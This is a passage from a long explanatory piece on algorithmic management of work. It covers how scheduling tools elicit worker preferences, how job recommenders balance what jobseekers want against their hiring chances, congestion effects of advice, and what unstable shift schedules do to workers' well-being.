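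Workers also chose which of two colleagues should get a shift, so that the tool could learn what they considered fair. The fairness models predicted 84% of the choices left out of their training, but the schedule models predicted only 56%, when guessing would get 50%. Differences between workers can't explain this, because each worker had their own model. According to the working-paper version, *Participatory Algorithmic Management for Worker Well-Being* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues), the tool treated every feature as simply present or absent, so it couldn't represent someone who will work Saturday if they get Monday off. Lee and colleagues recommend models that allow for such conditions. Twenty-eight answers may also be too few, especially if people are still making up their minds.

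One worker first said that total hours and a steady number of days mattered most to her. After comparing schedules, she agreed with the model that working only on weekdays came first and total hours second to last, and she planned to tell her manager. So the exercise can be useful even when the model predicts badly. Fifteen of the 25 workers preferred the schedule weights the model learned to the ones they had stated, but Lee and colleagues note that workers paid more attention to the weights than to the model's accuracy. An employer therefore shouldn't treat their approval as proof that the model works.

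Workers also pointed to things that the tool left out. One asked who would get the morning shift if many people wanted it, which can't be worked out by modelling a single person's wishes. Another said that everyone at his workplace performed well, so performance was little help in deciding who should get a shift. A third wanted a human to keep making the schedule because people have empathy and there is "more complexity and nuance". Several others wanted a person to at least approve the result.

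### Putting a price on hours

An employer weighing schedules against costs needs to know what a better schedule is worth in money. Wages are a poor guide to this. If people disliked irregular hours and employers compensated them, irregular jobs would pay more. But *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) reports that US workers whose hours change from week to week earn about 8% less than otherwise similar workers. This is probably because the same workers end up with bad pay and bad hours, not because they accept lower pay to get irregular hours.

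Mas and Pallais therefore ran an experiment while hiring for real call-centre jobs, which they advertised in 68 US metropolitan areas in 2016. They asked roughly 7,000 applicants to choose between two job descriptions. One was usually a 40-hour office job from nine to five on weekdays. For 640 applicants, the employer in the other job set the hours with one week's notice, and they varied from week to week and could include evenings and weekends. Mas and Pallais randomly varied the pay gap, so that either job could pay up to $5 an hour more. The gap at which half of applicants choose each job is what the difference is worth to the typical applicant.

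The figures below show how much hourly pay applicants would give up when the average wage on offer was about $17. A negative number means they would want extra pay.

| | Lower quartile | Average | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid hours set by the employer | $1.63 | $3.41 | $5.20 |
| To avoid irregular hours that stay the same each week | −$0.05 | $3.42 | $6.89 |
| To be able to work from home | $0.20 | $1.33 | $2.45 |
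| To set their own schedule | −$0.82 | $0.48 | $1.79 |

The average applicant would give up 20% of their pay to avoid hours set by the employer. The quarter who minded most would give up at least 31%, and the quarter who minded least would give up at most about 10%. A program that used the average for everyone would protect the first group too little and, for the second, spend money that could do more good elsewhere.

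The average is even more misleading for the option to set one's own schedule. On average, applicants would give up only about 3% of their pay for it, but around 60% put no value on it and a quarter would give up at least 10%. An employer who saw only the average might drop the option.

On average, applicants wanted as much extra pay for irregular hours that never changed as for hours that changed at short notice. They wanted 14% more to work afternoons and evenings and 19% more to work weekends, so Mas and Pallais conclude that people dislike the unsocial hours rather than the unpredictability. This is probably right for the average applicant, but the spread of answers suggests that it isn't true of everyone. The quarter who minded fixed irregular hours least would work them for no extra pay, while the quarter who minded changing hours least still wanted up to $1.63 more. This is weak evidence,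 because different people answered the two questions and the quartiles come from a fitted curve.

The experiment also can't show what people would pay to avoid less than a week's notice, because every job in it gave at least that much. In a survey for the City of Seattle's *Scheduling in Seattle*, nearly half of respondents said they would give up a 20% pay premium to be sure of a week's notice. In Farkas's data, the hours people worked typically differed from the previous day's schedule by more than an hour a week. A scheduling program should therefore have separate terms for unsocial hours and late changes, since reducing one may not reduce the other.

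Anyone who copies the method should also check whether people read the questions. Mas and Pallais showed some applicants a job whose description ended by saying that it was unavailable, and 13% chose it. If careless people pick at random, about a quarter of applicants were careless. With a share $\alpha$ choosing wrongly by accident, the true share who prefer an option is

$$P = \frac{\text{observed share} - \alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}.$$

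With $\alpha$ estimated at 0.145, an option that 20% of people choose actually appeals to only about 8%. Carelessness barely changes the average, but it makes people look more different from one another than they are.

Each applicant made only one choice, so the experiment shows how much applicants' preferences vary but not where any one of them falls in that range. It can help an employer set a starting weight, but not decide which of two people should get Saturday off. The price someone puts on a schedule also depends on how much pay they can afford to lose.

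### Asking about results: the heart-transplant study

A study of heart transplants suggests a different way to ask workers what they want. Earlier work on allocating organs mostly asked people which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that this confuses ends with means. They instead asked people to choose between two sets of results for the whole transplant system, then used a computer to work out which decisions would produce the results people preferred.

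Each set of results had six parts: the years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, the transplant rates for socially and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance that hearts travel. The model scores a set of results $x$ as a weighted sum,

$$u(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_6x_6,$$

and each answer rules out some weights. If someone accepts more deaths on the waiting list in return for more years of life per heart, they can't put nearly all the weight on waiting-list survival. The program picks questions that rule out as much as possible. The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, needed about 40 questions on average, although one needed only 17 and another 74.

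A weighted sum is a strong simplification, since it assumes, for example, that an extra year of life is worth the same however many people die waiting. Zilberstein and colleagues justify it partly with a proof that, assuming only that people never prefer less of a good thing, the information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

The researchers also compared the weighted sum with language models that read people's own explanations. Everyone answered ten further questions, and 13 people had explained their earlier choices in writing. The researchers gave three language models these 13 people's earlier answers and explanations, in some versions with the fitted weights, and asked them to predict the further answers. The weighted sum got 82.3% right and the best language-model method 79.2%. That difference is four answers out of 130, too few to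 show that weighted sums predict better, but the explanations didn't noticeably help either. Two of the models were small (GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral 7B), so a stronger one might predict better from the same text.

Participants gave an average weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and only 0.04 to distance. Relative to the mean, weights varied most for the transplant rate of biologically disadvantaged patients (mean 0.10, standard deviation 0.16). Weights can't be negative, so a few participants must have cared about this a lot.

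The researchers used the average weights to train a policy. In a simulation of 2019, it scored 95% of what perfect foresight would achieve, compared with 66% for the existing US policy. But giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life scored 92%, so optimising a single measure can work well if it is the one people care about most. The extra weights mainly helped groups that this measure did not account for, such as socially disadvantaged patients, whose transplant rate rose from 61% to 66%.

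An employer could use the same approach to set the weights for a whole team. Staff might compare a month with few late changes but more weekend work to one with the opposite, without needing to know how the program builds a rota. They would still need another way to request particular days off. Workers would also have more reason to misstate their preferences than the transplant participants did, because they would be choosing their own hours, while most of the participants will probably never need the system they judged.

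### Whether language models add nuance

Language models have a clear advantage in collecting preferences, because workers can tell them things that no form asks about. They can also save people effort. In a course-allocation experiment, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, used models to answer long series of questions on people's behalf, which made the allocation up to 20% more efficient.

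Even when workers describe their preferences in words, the optimiser that builds a rota needs numbers. *ASTOR* (2026) tests the conversion using a standard set of nurse-rostering problems, in which each request has a weight of 1, 2, 3 or 100. The researchers replaced the weights with phrases of different strength, and each method had to turn the phrases back into numbers. With the original weights, a program would refuse up to 33 requests of weight 3 to grant one of weight 100. If the largest weight were 10, it would refuse at most three. Both sets of weights rank the requests in the same order, and *ASTOR* notes that the published weights are not the only possible choice. Knowing that a nurse considers a day off very important therefore doesn't settle how many colleagues should lose theirs for it.

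A language model's judgements can still amount to a set of weights. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a model scored candidates' profiles, and a simple weighted sum of their attributes explained 90% of the variation in its scores. The model sensibly took off more points for skills far from those required (0.7) than for closely related ones (0.3). Wanting part-time work made almost no difference, and the model's explanations described it as something to negotiate later. Nobody had chosen to treat it that way, and an employer might or might not agree with it.

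For now, language models seem more useful as interviewers than as judges. A model could ask a worker to explain a request, suggest how much weight to give it, and show the resulting rota. The worker could then correct the suggestion. The scheduling tests are not yet evidence that this works, because they use requests written by researchers.

### How the answers can mislead

Preferences go out of date. A student's timetable changes each term, and a new parent may suddenly need different shifts. Unruh borrows the phrase "fossilised preference models" for systems that keep using old answers. Lee and colleagues recommend using their tool repeatedly, but few people will answer 28 questions every month. In the transplant study, those who gave up did so after about eight questions. An employer could let requests expire and ask only what has changed, provided the program handles updates correctly.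 One test in *MAPLE* (2026) makes such updates to a rota for 38 nurses, first adding requests for days off one at a time and later replacing the whole list.

People may also want little because they have had few options. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Jon Elster compared people who have them to the fable's fox, who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to be content with less, so their satisfaction is poor evidence of how well they live. Martha Nussbaum's answer is to look at what people are able to do and be, and to guarantee everyone a minimum regardless of what they say they want.

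This could easily happen with rotas, since someone who has never had a regular day off may not think to ask for one. Lee and colleagues suspect that many shift workers have never formed preferences about schedules, because employers ask them only when they can work. Showing workers schedules that the workplace doesn't yet offer, or letting them try one for a month, would help them form some. Employers can also record outcomes such as lost sleep, which depend less on what people have learned to expect.

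There is some evidence that workers don't simply get used to bad hours. In a national survey, Mas and Pallais found that people whose employers already gave them irregular schedules would give up 27% of their pay to avoid such a job, compared with 31% for everyone else. Only 218 people had these schedules, so the real gap could be much larger, but many of them clearly still disliked their hours. People who could already work from home valued the option at 19% of pay, compared with 9% for others. Either those who cared most had found such jobs, or people learned to value the arrangement once they had it. Some people do like working nights, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every surprising preference as adaptive.

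Workers also have reasons to misreport what they want. Someone who marks every request as essential will get more of them granted if the program treats them all as essential. Giving each worker a fixed number of points to divide among requests limits this but doesn't stop it. Suppose a worker has ten points and wants both Saturday and Tuesday off. If few colleagues want Tuesday, the worker can put all ten points on Saturday and probably get both. Having workers take turns in a random order, each choosing a whole week of shifts, removes the incentive because each person takes the best shifts left, but then how strongly they want a shift no longer affects who gets it.

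Job applicants have the opposite incentive, to seem easy-going. Mas and Pallais promised applicants that nobody would look at their choices before deciding whom to hire. They also compared the answers with the national survey, where nobody had a job at stake. Both groups valued setting their own schedule at about 3% of pay. But survey respondents would give up 29% of their pay to avoid hours set by the employer, while applicants would give up only 20%. Some applicants may have hidden their dislike, but the gap could also exist because the survey covered different people in different jobs.

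Fear of how the employer will use the answers can have the same effect. Workers may worry about getting fewer hours if they refuse evening shifts, or about who will read their answer if they name a colleague they can't stand. *StaffPro* (2025), a staffing system built on a language model, has a template that stores preferences about teammates alongside each person's salary and work history. A manager in Lee and colleagues' study thought a preference tool would help young workers who are nervous about speaking up, but it will help only if they trust it.

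Anonymous surveys are enough to set a team's overall weights, as in the transplant study. Individual requests can't be anonymous, because the program must match each day off to a worker. The employer could keep these requests away from managers and use them only for scheduling. In a team of six, though, the manager could probably work out from the finished rota who had asked for what. Workers would therefore also need someone outside management to make sure nobody loses hours for making honest requests.

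## Suggesting jobs people want and can get

A jobseeker who wants a particular job needs an employer to choose them, whereas a shift worker who wants Saturday off needs only a rota that allows it. A recommender that ranks jobs only by what people want may therefore suggest jobs they have little chance of getting, while one that ranks jobs only by people's chances may suggest mostly jobs they don't want. Bied and colleagues worked out how to combine the two criteria and tested several combinations in field experiments with France Travail, the French public employment service.

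### Two rankings of the same vacancies

The researchers started with two recommenders. One closely follows the agency's own system. It compares each vacancy with the criteria people gave when they registered, such as their occupation, lowest acceptable wage and longest commute. It rates the match on each criterion from 0 to 1, and the vacancy's score is a weighted sum of these ratings. Occupation and skills each have a weight of 0.332, distance 0.1, wage 0.066, working hours 0.033, and the type and length of contract 0.003. The criteria come from jobseekers, but the agency set the weights. Under these weights, the wrong hours lower a vacancy's score only a tenth as much as the wrong occupation, and a temporary contract instead of a permanent one barely lowers it.

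Bied and colleagues looked at which vacancies jobseekers in transport and logistics applied for, out of those they had clicked on. An acceptable distance mattered about as much as the right occupation, whereas the agency gives occupation more than three times the weight of distance. The estimate for distance is imprecise and covers a single sector, but it is a good reason to check such weights against what people do, or to ask people about the trade-offs directly.

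The agency's real system also excludes some vacancies. When the researchers tried this, 15% of jobseekers got no suggestions and about half got fewer than ten. They left the exclusions out of their own version so that everyone received a full list.

The other recommender, Vadore, is a neural network trained on records of people who had found work. It learned to score the vacancy each person got above vacancies they did not get. In a test on later records, Vadore's top 100 included the job the person got in about 57% of cases, compared with about 5% for the ranking by stated criteria.

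Ranking jobs by hiring chances gives very different results from ranking them by a person's stated criteria. Bied and colleagues compared the two rankings for 60,299 people seeking work in transport and logistics, with 18,873 vacancies to choose from. The job with the best hiring chances ranked 2,027th on average by stated criteria, with a median of 381st. The job that best fitted a person's criteria ranked 4,403rd on average by hiring chances, with a median of 3,093rd. The typical chance of success was 6% for the first job and 2% for the second.

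### What a suggestion is worth

To decide how to combine the rankings, Bied and colleagues modelled what happens when a jobseeker comes across a vacancy. The person knows $p$, their chance of getting the job if they apply. Applying takes effort, which costs them $k$, and a rejection costs them $R$ in disappointment. They apply if the job is good enough to justify the risk, which means that its value to them must exceed

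$$c + \frac{k + R}{p},$$

where $c$ depends on what they can expect if they keep searching. When $p$ falls from 10% to 5%, the second term doubles, so a long shot has to be more attractive than a safe bet.

Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a job's value exceeds this minimum for a typical person with the same recorded characteristics. Individuals also have reasons for liking or disliking a job that no database contains, and the model represents these with a random term $\varepsilon$. A person applies if $\Delta + \varepsilon$ is above zero. If $\varepsilon$ follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve much like the normal one, and the unit of measurement is its scale, the chance of applying is

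$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

A suggestion is worth nothing to someone who ignores it. To someone who applies, it is worth $p(\Delta + \varepsilon)$ on average, after the costs of applying and of possible rejection. Averaging over all values of $\varepsilon$ gives the welfare score:

$$\text{score} = p \log(1 + e^{\Delta}) = -p \log(1 - a).$$

The two forms are equal because $1 - a$ is $1/(1 + e^{\Delta})$. An agency that uses the second form only has to predict who will apply and who will succeed, and it has records of both. It doesn't have to measure how much anyone likes a job.

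The score also equals the chance of applying, $a$, times the chance of success, times the average gain to people who apply, $-\log(1-a)/a$. The average gain is close to 1 when few people would apply, and rises to 1.05 when a tenth would and 1.39 when half would, because a job that attracts more people also tends to be worth more to each of them.

Four invented vacancies show how much the choice of ranking can matter.

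| Vacancy | Chance of success $p$ | Chance of applying $a$ | Chance of a hire $p \times a$ | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.0060 | 0.0071 |
| B | 0.062 | 0.10 | 0.0062 | 0.0065 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.0040 | 0.0041 |
| D | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 |

A recommender that ranks by chance of success puts C first, although 96% of people would ignore it. One that ranks by applications puts D first, although 199 of every 200 applicants would not get the job. Ranking by expected hires puts B first, with 6.2 hires for every 1,000 people who see the vacancy, compared with 6.0 for A. The welfare score puts A first because people hired for A would gain more than people hired for B.

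Bied and colleagues describe this as an instance of the inversion problem, the difficulty of inferring what would be good for people from what they do. An application shows that someone thought it worth applying, but not how much they stood to gain or how likely they were to succeed. A click shows even less, since clicking takes almost no effort. A hire shows that both sides agreed, but a system that counts hires treats a job someone barely wanted the same as one they had hoped for.

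The welfare score is based on the assumption that people know their chances of being hired. Someone who wrongly believes that employers will reject them won't apply, and the score then counts the job as one they don't want. That person may need the suggestion more than anyone. The score is also affected by adaptive preferences, because people who have learned to expect little may not apply for better jobs.

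### The two experiments

In March 2022, Bied and colleagues emailed 102,314 jobseekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, of whom 18,947 opened the survey and took part. Each participant was offered ten vacancies chosen by one of five algorithms, assigned at random. One algorithm was Vadore and another was the ranking by stated criteria. The other three kept the quarter, half or three quarters of a pool of vacancies where the person's hiring chances were best, then ranked these by stated criteria.

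The half-and-half mixture did best on clicks and ratings. People clicked on its suggestions 0.64 percentage points more often than on those chosen by stated criteria alone, an increase of about 15%, and rated them 0.24 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Vadore's lead over the stated criteria was 0.46 percentage points for clicks and 0.15 points for ratings. The difference between the mixture and Vadore is small compared with the margin of error, so the experiment is better evidence that stated criteria do badly on their own than that a mixture beats ranking by hiring chances alone. There were no clear differences in applications. Vadore's lead was more than tenfold on old records but only about 11% in clicks. This is partly because the two tests measure different things, but it is also a reason for caution about judging a recommender by historical data.

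The second experiment, in June 2023, tested six algorithms with 30,973 participants. It reused Vadore and the stated criteria, along with a model that predicted applications. Vadore.2, an improved version of Vadore, also predicted hires, but its inputs included the matches on stated criteria and the predicted applications. The fifth algorithm combined Vadore.2 with the stated criteria. The sixth, XGBoost, predicted hires like the original Vadore but used a different learning method, so the researchers could tell whether a gain came from the method or the target.

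The table shows clicks and applications per 1,000 suggestions, compared with the ranking by stated criteria. The last column gives each algorithm's estimated welfare as a share of the welfare from the best possible list, which is the ten available vacancies with the highest welfare scores for each person.

| Algorithm | Extra clicks | Extra applications | Share of best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
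| Stated criteria | – | – | 24% |
| XGBoost (hires) | 10.0 | 2.2 | 61% |
| Vadore (hires) | 7.5 | 0.9 (not significant) | 63% |
| Vadore.2 mixed with stated criteria | 11.4 | 2.2 | 73% |
| Predicted applications | 12.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 91% |

Vadore.2 and the application model roughly doubled the rate at which people applied. The application model did best on clicks, applications and ratings, but it came second on welfare because its suggestions had a lower estimated chance of success than those of Vadore.2 (1.4% against 1.9%). An agency that judged the algorithms by applications would therefore have picked one that was slightly worse on welfare than the best.

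The gap between Vadore.2 and the best possible list was also small, partly because people applied for so few of the vacancies. When the chance of applying is well below 1%, the third factor in the welfare score is almost 1, so the score is nearly the same as the chance of a hire. In the experiment the two differed by about half a percent. At such low rates, the contrast between A and B in the example would disappear, but ranking by success or applications alone would still lead to mistakes. Bied and colleagues warn that the gap could be much larger where recommendations have more influence on what people apply for.

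Participants' behaviour also supports the model's main assumption. Across both experiments, people were more likely to apply when a vacancy fitted their criteria better and when their estimated chance of success was higher.

The welfare estimates are less secure than the figures for clicks and applications because very few suggestions led to hires. There were three hires in the first experiment, and the rates reported for the second imply about 30 from almost 310,000 suggestions. The researchers had to estimate everyone's chance of success from these few cases, using the scores of the algorithms they were comparing. Only Vadore.2's score clearly predicted success, and the application model's score was the strongest predictor of applications. The welfare estimates therefore depend largely on the scores of the two algorithms that came out on top, which probably favours them. Vadore.2 produced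 no more actual hires than the stated criteria did, and its mixture with the criteria produced more, but with so few hires these differences could easily be chance.

Neither experiment had an untreated control group, so they can't show whether receiving a list helped people. However, *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which an online job search platform suggested suitable occupations to long-term unemployed people. The advice made them more likely to find a stable job and to reach a set level of earnings, with larger effects for those who had been out of work longer.

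An agency should also be careful about judging a recommender by hires once people are used to it. Bied and colleagues show that people who expect more good suggestions can be choosier, and so take fewer of the jobs on any given list even though they are better off.

The objective is still narrow in one respect, because it counts the welfare of the jobseeker who receives the list but not that of firms or other jobseekers. The score would not change if an employer received dozens of unsuitable applications, or if another jobseeker missed out on a job to someone who heard of it only through the recommender.

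### When good advice reaches everyone

Suppose a warehouse has one opening and ten people usually apply for such jobs. A recommender trained on old records would put a suitable applicant's chance at about 10%, which may be enough to rank the job first for many people. If 40 more apply because of the suggestion, the average chance falls to 2% and the prediction is no longer accurate. Economists call this effect congestion. Vadore's inputs include the number of applications a vacancy has already received, which helps, but doesn't account for the applications that today's suggestions will cause.

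The best evidence that congestion matters comes from Denmark, where people on unemployment benefit must log in to the public employment service's website at least once a week. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022) used this site to test two simple kinds of advice on 92,098 people from March 2019. One was the number of vacancies within 50 km in the occupations people had chosen. The other was a list of up to three further occupations, based on the moves that unemployed people in the same occupation had made in earlier years. Some people received one kind, some both, and a control group saw only general information about the site.

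The researchers also varied the share of jobseekers who received advice in each area. Nobody received it in ten of Denmark's 98 municipalities, about 60% did in 44, and about 90% did in the other 44. For each municipality, the researchers then calculated the share of jobseekers who received advice there and in neighbouring municipalities.

Where fewer than half of jobseekers received advice, either kind raised people's working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year, with earnings rising by about 12,500 kroner (roughly €1,700). Where between half and three quarters received it, only the vacancy counts helped, raising hours by 2.6%. Where more than three quarters received it, neither kind helped. A small pilot would have shown a large gain that disappeared when the agency extended the advice to everyone.

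Other people who had received advice lost out. Altmann and colleagues found no harm to the control group, whose earnings may even have risen slightly as more of their neighbours received advice. Data on applications suggest that advice led people to occupations with less competition when few had it, but that when many had it, they competed with each other in those occupations, while people without advice faced fewer rivals in the occupations the others had left.

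This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on earnings. The effects on competition were clearest in the first four weeks and less certain over the whole year. The advice also changed behaviour surprisingly little, given its large effects. People who received occupational suggestions sent 27.1% of their applications to the suggested kinds of occupation, compared with 26.5% in the control group. The largest gains also come from a particular set of places. Advice reached at least 60% of people in every municipality that had it, so someone with advice could live in a low-share area only if their municipality bordered one of the ten without it. However, there was no such pattern among people who were unemployed a year earlier, which makes it less likely that these places simply had better labour markets.

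One remedy is to advise fewer people and choose those who benefit most. In the areas where few people received advice, occupational suggestions raised working hours about four times as much for people whose own occupations had few vacancies per jobseeker as for those with better prospects. An agency could limit these suggestions to the first group. That would limit competition for the suggested jobs and direct help to the people who find it hardest to get work, which the agency may want to do anyway.

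### Spreading the suggestions

Another remedy is to draw up all the lists together, so that similar people don't all receive the same suggestions. In this example, each number is how much a person would gain on average from a suggestion if nobody else received it, and each vacancy has room for one person.

| | Vacancy X | Vacancy Y | Vacancy Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
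| Person 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

A recommender that treats each person separately sends all three to X. Their gains appear to total 26, but if all three apply and each has a third of their usual chance, the real total is less than 9. Sending person 1 to Y, person 2 to X and person 3 to Z gives 23. Person 1 gains one unit less than if they had X to themselves, and person 3 gains two less, but both do far better than if all three applied to X.

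With thousands of people and vacancies, nobody can find the best arrangement by trying them all. *ReCon* (Mashayekhi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called optimal transport, which originally dealt with problems such as moving goods from several warehouses to several shops as cheaply as possible. Here the program "moves" people to jobs. Let $d_{ui}$ be the cost of matching person $u$ with vacancy $i$, which is low for a good match, and let $f_{ui}$ be how much of person $u$'s list goes to that vacancy. The program looks for the plan that minimises

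$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} f_{ui}\, d_{ui}, \qquad f_{ui} \ge 0,$$

under two further sets of constraints. The amounts for each person must add up to the length of their list, and the amounts for each vacancy must add up to its share of the suggestions. Without the constraints on vacancies, everyone would simply get their own best matches again. A fast procedure called the Sinkhorn algorithm makes the calculation practical for large numbers of people.

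An agency doesn't need to follow the plan exactly. *ReCon* treats spreading people across jobs as one goal alongside the quality of each match, so a designer can choose how much match quality to give up for less crowding. Bied and colleagues note that an agency could add optimal transport as a last step, after an existing recommender has scored each pair. The agency could then use the welfare score to set the transport costs, with higher scores giving lower costs.

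Using the score this way means weighing one person's gain against another's, which separate lists avoid. The program does this when it puts person 2 ahead of person 1. The welfare score measures each gain relative to the spread of people's unexplained likes and dislikes, and adding the scores treats a unit as equally valuable to everyone. An agency that wanted to prioritise people who had been out of work for years would have to give their gains a larger weight.

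The largest test of congestion-aware advice took place in France in late 2019. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, worked with La Bonne Boîte, a public website that suggests firms likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised a vacancy. They used a different method from optimal transport for the same purpose. Their model combined each firm's predicted hiring, the distance between its jobs and the person's occupation, and a penalty for crowding, because each extra application to a firm adds less than the one before. A program then set the probability of recommending each firm to each person to maximise the expected number of jobs filled in the area.

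The researchers emailed suggestions to 533,557 jobseekers and compared them with 266,740 who got no email. About 19% of each group found work over the next four months, with no significant difference between them. The share who found short-term work rose by 0.14 percentage points, about 1% of its usual level, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.09). The share who found long-term work fell slightly, though not significantly. The program's objective was employment and didn't separately include how much people wanted the jobs, so it might have succeeded by its own measure without raising the welfare score.

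The suggestions were good. An email recommending a firm made a person 18% more likely to go to work there. About one in 143 applications to recommended firms succeeded, compared with an estimated one in 386 if people had applied to the website's firms indiscriminately. But few people changed what they did. They applied to 7.3% of the firms recommended to them, and Behaghel and colleagues estimate that they would have applied to 6.2% anyway.

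This also left the remedy for congestion largely untested. The researchers recommended some firms about twice as often as others to see whether applicants to those recommended more often would do worse. An application's chance of success seemed to fall as a firm received more applications, but the emails produced too few extra applications to estimate this effect precisely.

An agency that wants to limit crowding should therefore count expected applications instead of suggestions. In Bied and colleagues' second experiment, the best algorithm would have drawn about 60 applications from 10,000 suggestions. If the agency had let each vacancy appear on only ten lists, most vacancies would have gained no applicants. The same limit might be too loose where people follow advice more closely, so the agency would have to measure how often people apply to suggested jobs and adjust the limit as that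 rate changes.

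## Putting stable hours and preferences into a shift schedule

A jobseeker can ignore a recommendation, but shift workers mostly have to work the hours on the rota. What a scheduling program counts or leaves out therefore directly affects their weeks.

### The scheduling problem

As in the staff-rota model described earlier, let $x_{eds}$ equal 1 if employee $e$ works shift $s$ on day $d$ and 0 if not. If the employee earns $c_e$ an hour and the shift lasts $h_s$ hours, the total labour cost is

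$$C = \sum_{e}\sum_{d}\sum_{s} c_e h_s x_{eds}.$$

The cheapest rota would have nobody working, so the program needs a coverage constraint. If the shop needs at least $r_{dt}$ people in hour $t$ of day $d$, then

$$\sum_{e}\sum_{s} a_{st}\, x_{eds} \ge r_{dt},$$

where $a_{st}$ is 1 if shift $s$ includes hour $t$ and 0 if not. Legal rest rules are constraints too. Suppose the law requires ten hours between shifts. For every late shift $s$ and early shift $s'$ the next day that are closer together than that,

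$$x_{eds} + x_{e,d+1,s'} \le 1,$$

so nobody can work both. Retail workers call this combination a "clopening", because the same person closes the shop and then opens it.

A cost-only program minimises $C$ under these constraints. A broader one minimises

$$C + p_L L + p_V V + p_U U.$$

$L$ is the number of late changes, meaning shifts that the employer adds, cancels or moves after publishing the rota. $V$ is the difference between each person's hours this week and their usual hours, added up over all staff. $U$ is the number of requests the program refuses. Each $p$ is a weight in dollars, so if $p_L$ is 10, the program will spend up to $10 in wages to avoid one late change.

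Someone who gets a steady eight hours a week but wants 25 adds nothing to $V$, so the employer would need another term for hours below what people want. $U$ counts refusals regardless of who receives them, so the program could refuse the same person every week.

A draft rota has no late changes yet, so the program has to estimate how many it will need, for instance by testing it against several forecasts of demand. After publication, the program can count changes by comparing the new rota with the old one. Both counts should leave out changes that workers ask for, since a swap that suits both people does no harm.

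### What a cost-only program does

Suppose a shop opens from 11:00 to 19:00. It needs one person all day and a second from 12:00 to 14:00 and from 17:00 to 19:00, and everyone earns $15 an hour. Paying the second person from 12:00 to 19:00 would cost $105, but covering only the two busy periods costs $60, so the program schedules only those. Either one worker has an unpaid gap of three hours in the middle of the day, or two workers each travel in for a two-hour shift. Both options cost the same, so the program ranks them equally.

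If a new forecast on Thursday shows lower demand for Friday evening, rerunning the program cancels the 17:00 shift and saves another $30. The worker loses two hours' pay and may already have paid for childcare. The program produces short, split and cancelled shifts because they match paid hours to demand as closely as possible, even though nobody decided that staff should have them.

Some of the instability doesn't save money. Giving four part-timers 15 hours each every week costs the same as giving them 25, 20, 10 and 5 hours one week and the reverse the next. A program that minimises only cost may return either rota, so people's hours can swing for no reason. Even a tiny $p_V$ would keep their hours steady here at no extra cost.

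Gap, the US clothing chain, used a similar process when researchers began working with it in 2015. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company turned a sales forecast into a weekly budget of hours for each store. Software then divided the hours among staff according to their stated availability. In one store, the weekly hours of the 21 part-timers varied widely from person to person and week to week, while their average stayed fairly stable. This pattern would be expected if the program assigned hours without regard to who got them, though changes in people's availability could also explain some of it.

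### The price of a late change

Suppose a manager has two plans for the month. Plan 1 costs $10,000 and has 40 late changes, while Plan 2 costs $10,300 and has 10. The program compares the following totals.

| Price of a late change | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $10,300 | Plan 1 |
| $5 | $10,200 | $10,350 | Plan 1 |
| $10 | $10,400 | $10,400 | Neither |
| $15 | $10,600 | $10,450 | Plan 2 |

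Plan 2 costs $300 more than plan 1 and avoids 30 late changes, so it is the better choice if avoiding each late change is worth more than $10. A program with no term for late changes sets their price at zero, so it would choose plan 1 even if plan 2 cost only a dollar more.

The last few late changes are often the most expensive to avoid. Suppose a third plan costs $10,900 and has no late changes. It avoids the 10 that remain in plan 2 for an extra $600, or $60 each. If the price set on a late change is between $10 and $60, the program picks plan 2. If a constraint forbade late changes, the program would pick the third plan whatever it cost.

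The employer has to set a price for late changes. That price includes their cost to the business, such as sales lost when the shop is short of experienced staff, and their cost to workers, which choice experiments like Mas and Pallais's can help to estimate.

### What unstable hours do to workers

For *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, Schneider and Harknett (2019) surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at 80 of the biggest US retail and food-service companies. They recruited the workers through Facebook adverts between June 2016 and October 2017 and weighted the answers to match the make-up of the service workforce. About two thirds of workers got less than two weeks' notice of their schedules, and a third got less than one week's. In the previous month, half had worked a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next day (a "clopening"), 26%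 had been on call and 14% had had a shift cancelled.

Workers with unstable schedules were worse off on every measure. The figures below compare workers who had a shift cancelled with those who didn't, after adjusting for pay, household income, hours, family situation and other characteristics.

| | Shift cancelled | No shift cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distress | 64% | 43% |
| Fair or poor sleep | 82% | 72% |
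| Not too happy | 43% | 26% |

These associations don't show how much of the difference the cancellations caused. A manager who cancels shifts may also be unpleasant in other ways, and people in distress may find it harder to get a job with better hours. Schneider and Harknett also found that schedules were more strongly related to well-being than wages were. That finding is a reason to take schedules seriously, but it is open to the same doubts.

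In an earlier working paper, Schneider and Harknett (2018) found that money problems at home explained part of the link between unstable schedules and poor well-being, but conflict between work and the rest of life explained much more. If that is right, paying people extra for late schedule changes would make up for only part of the harm.

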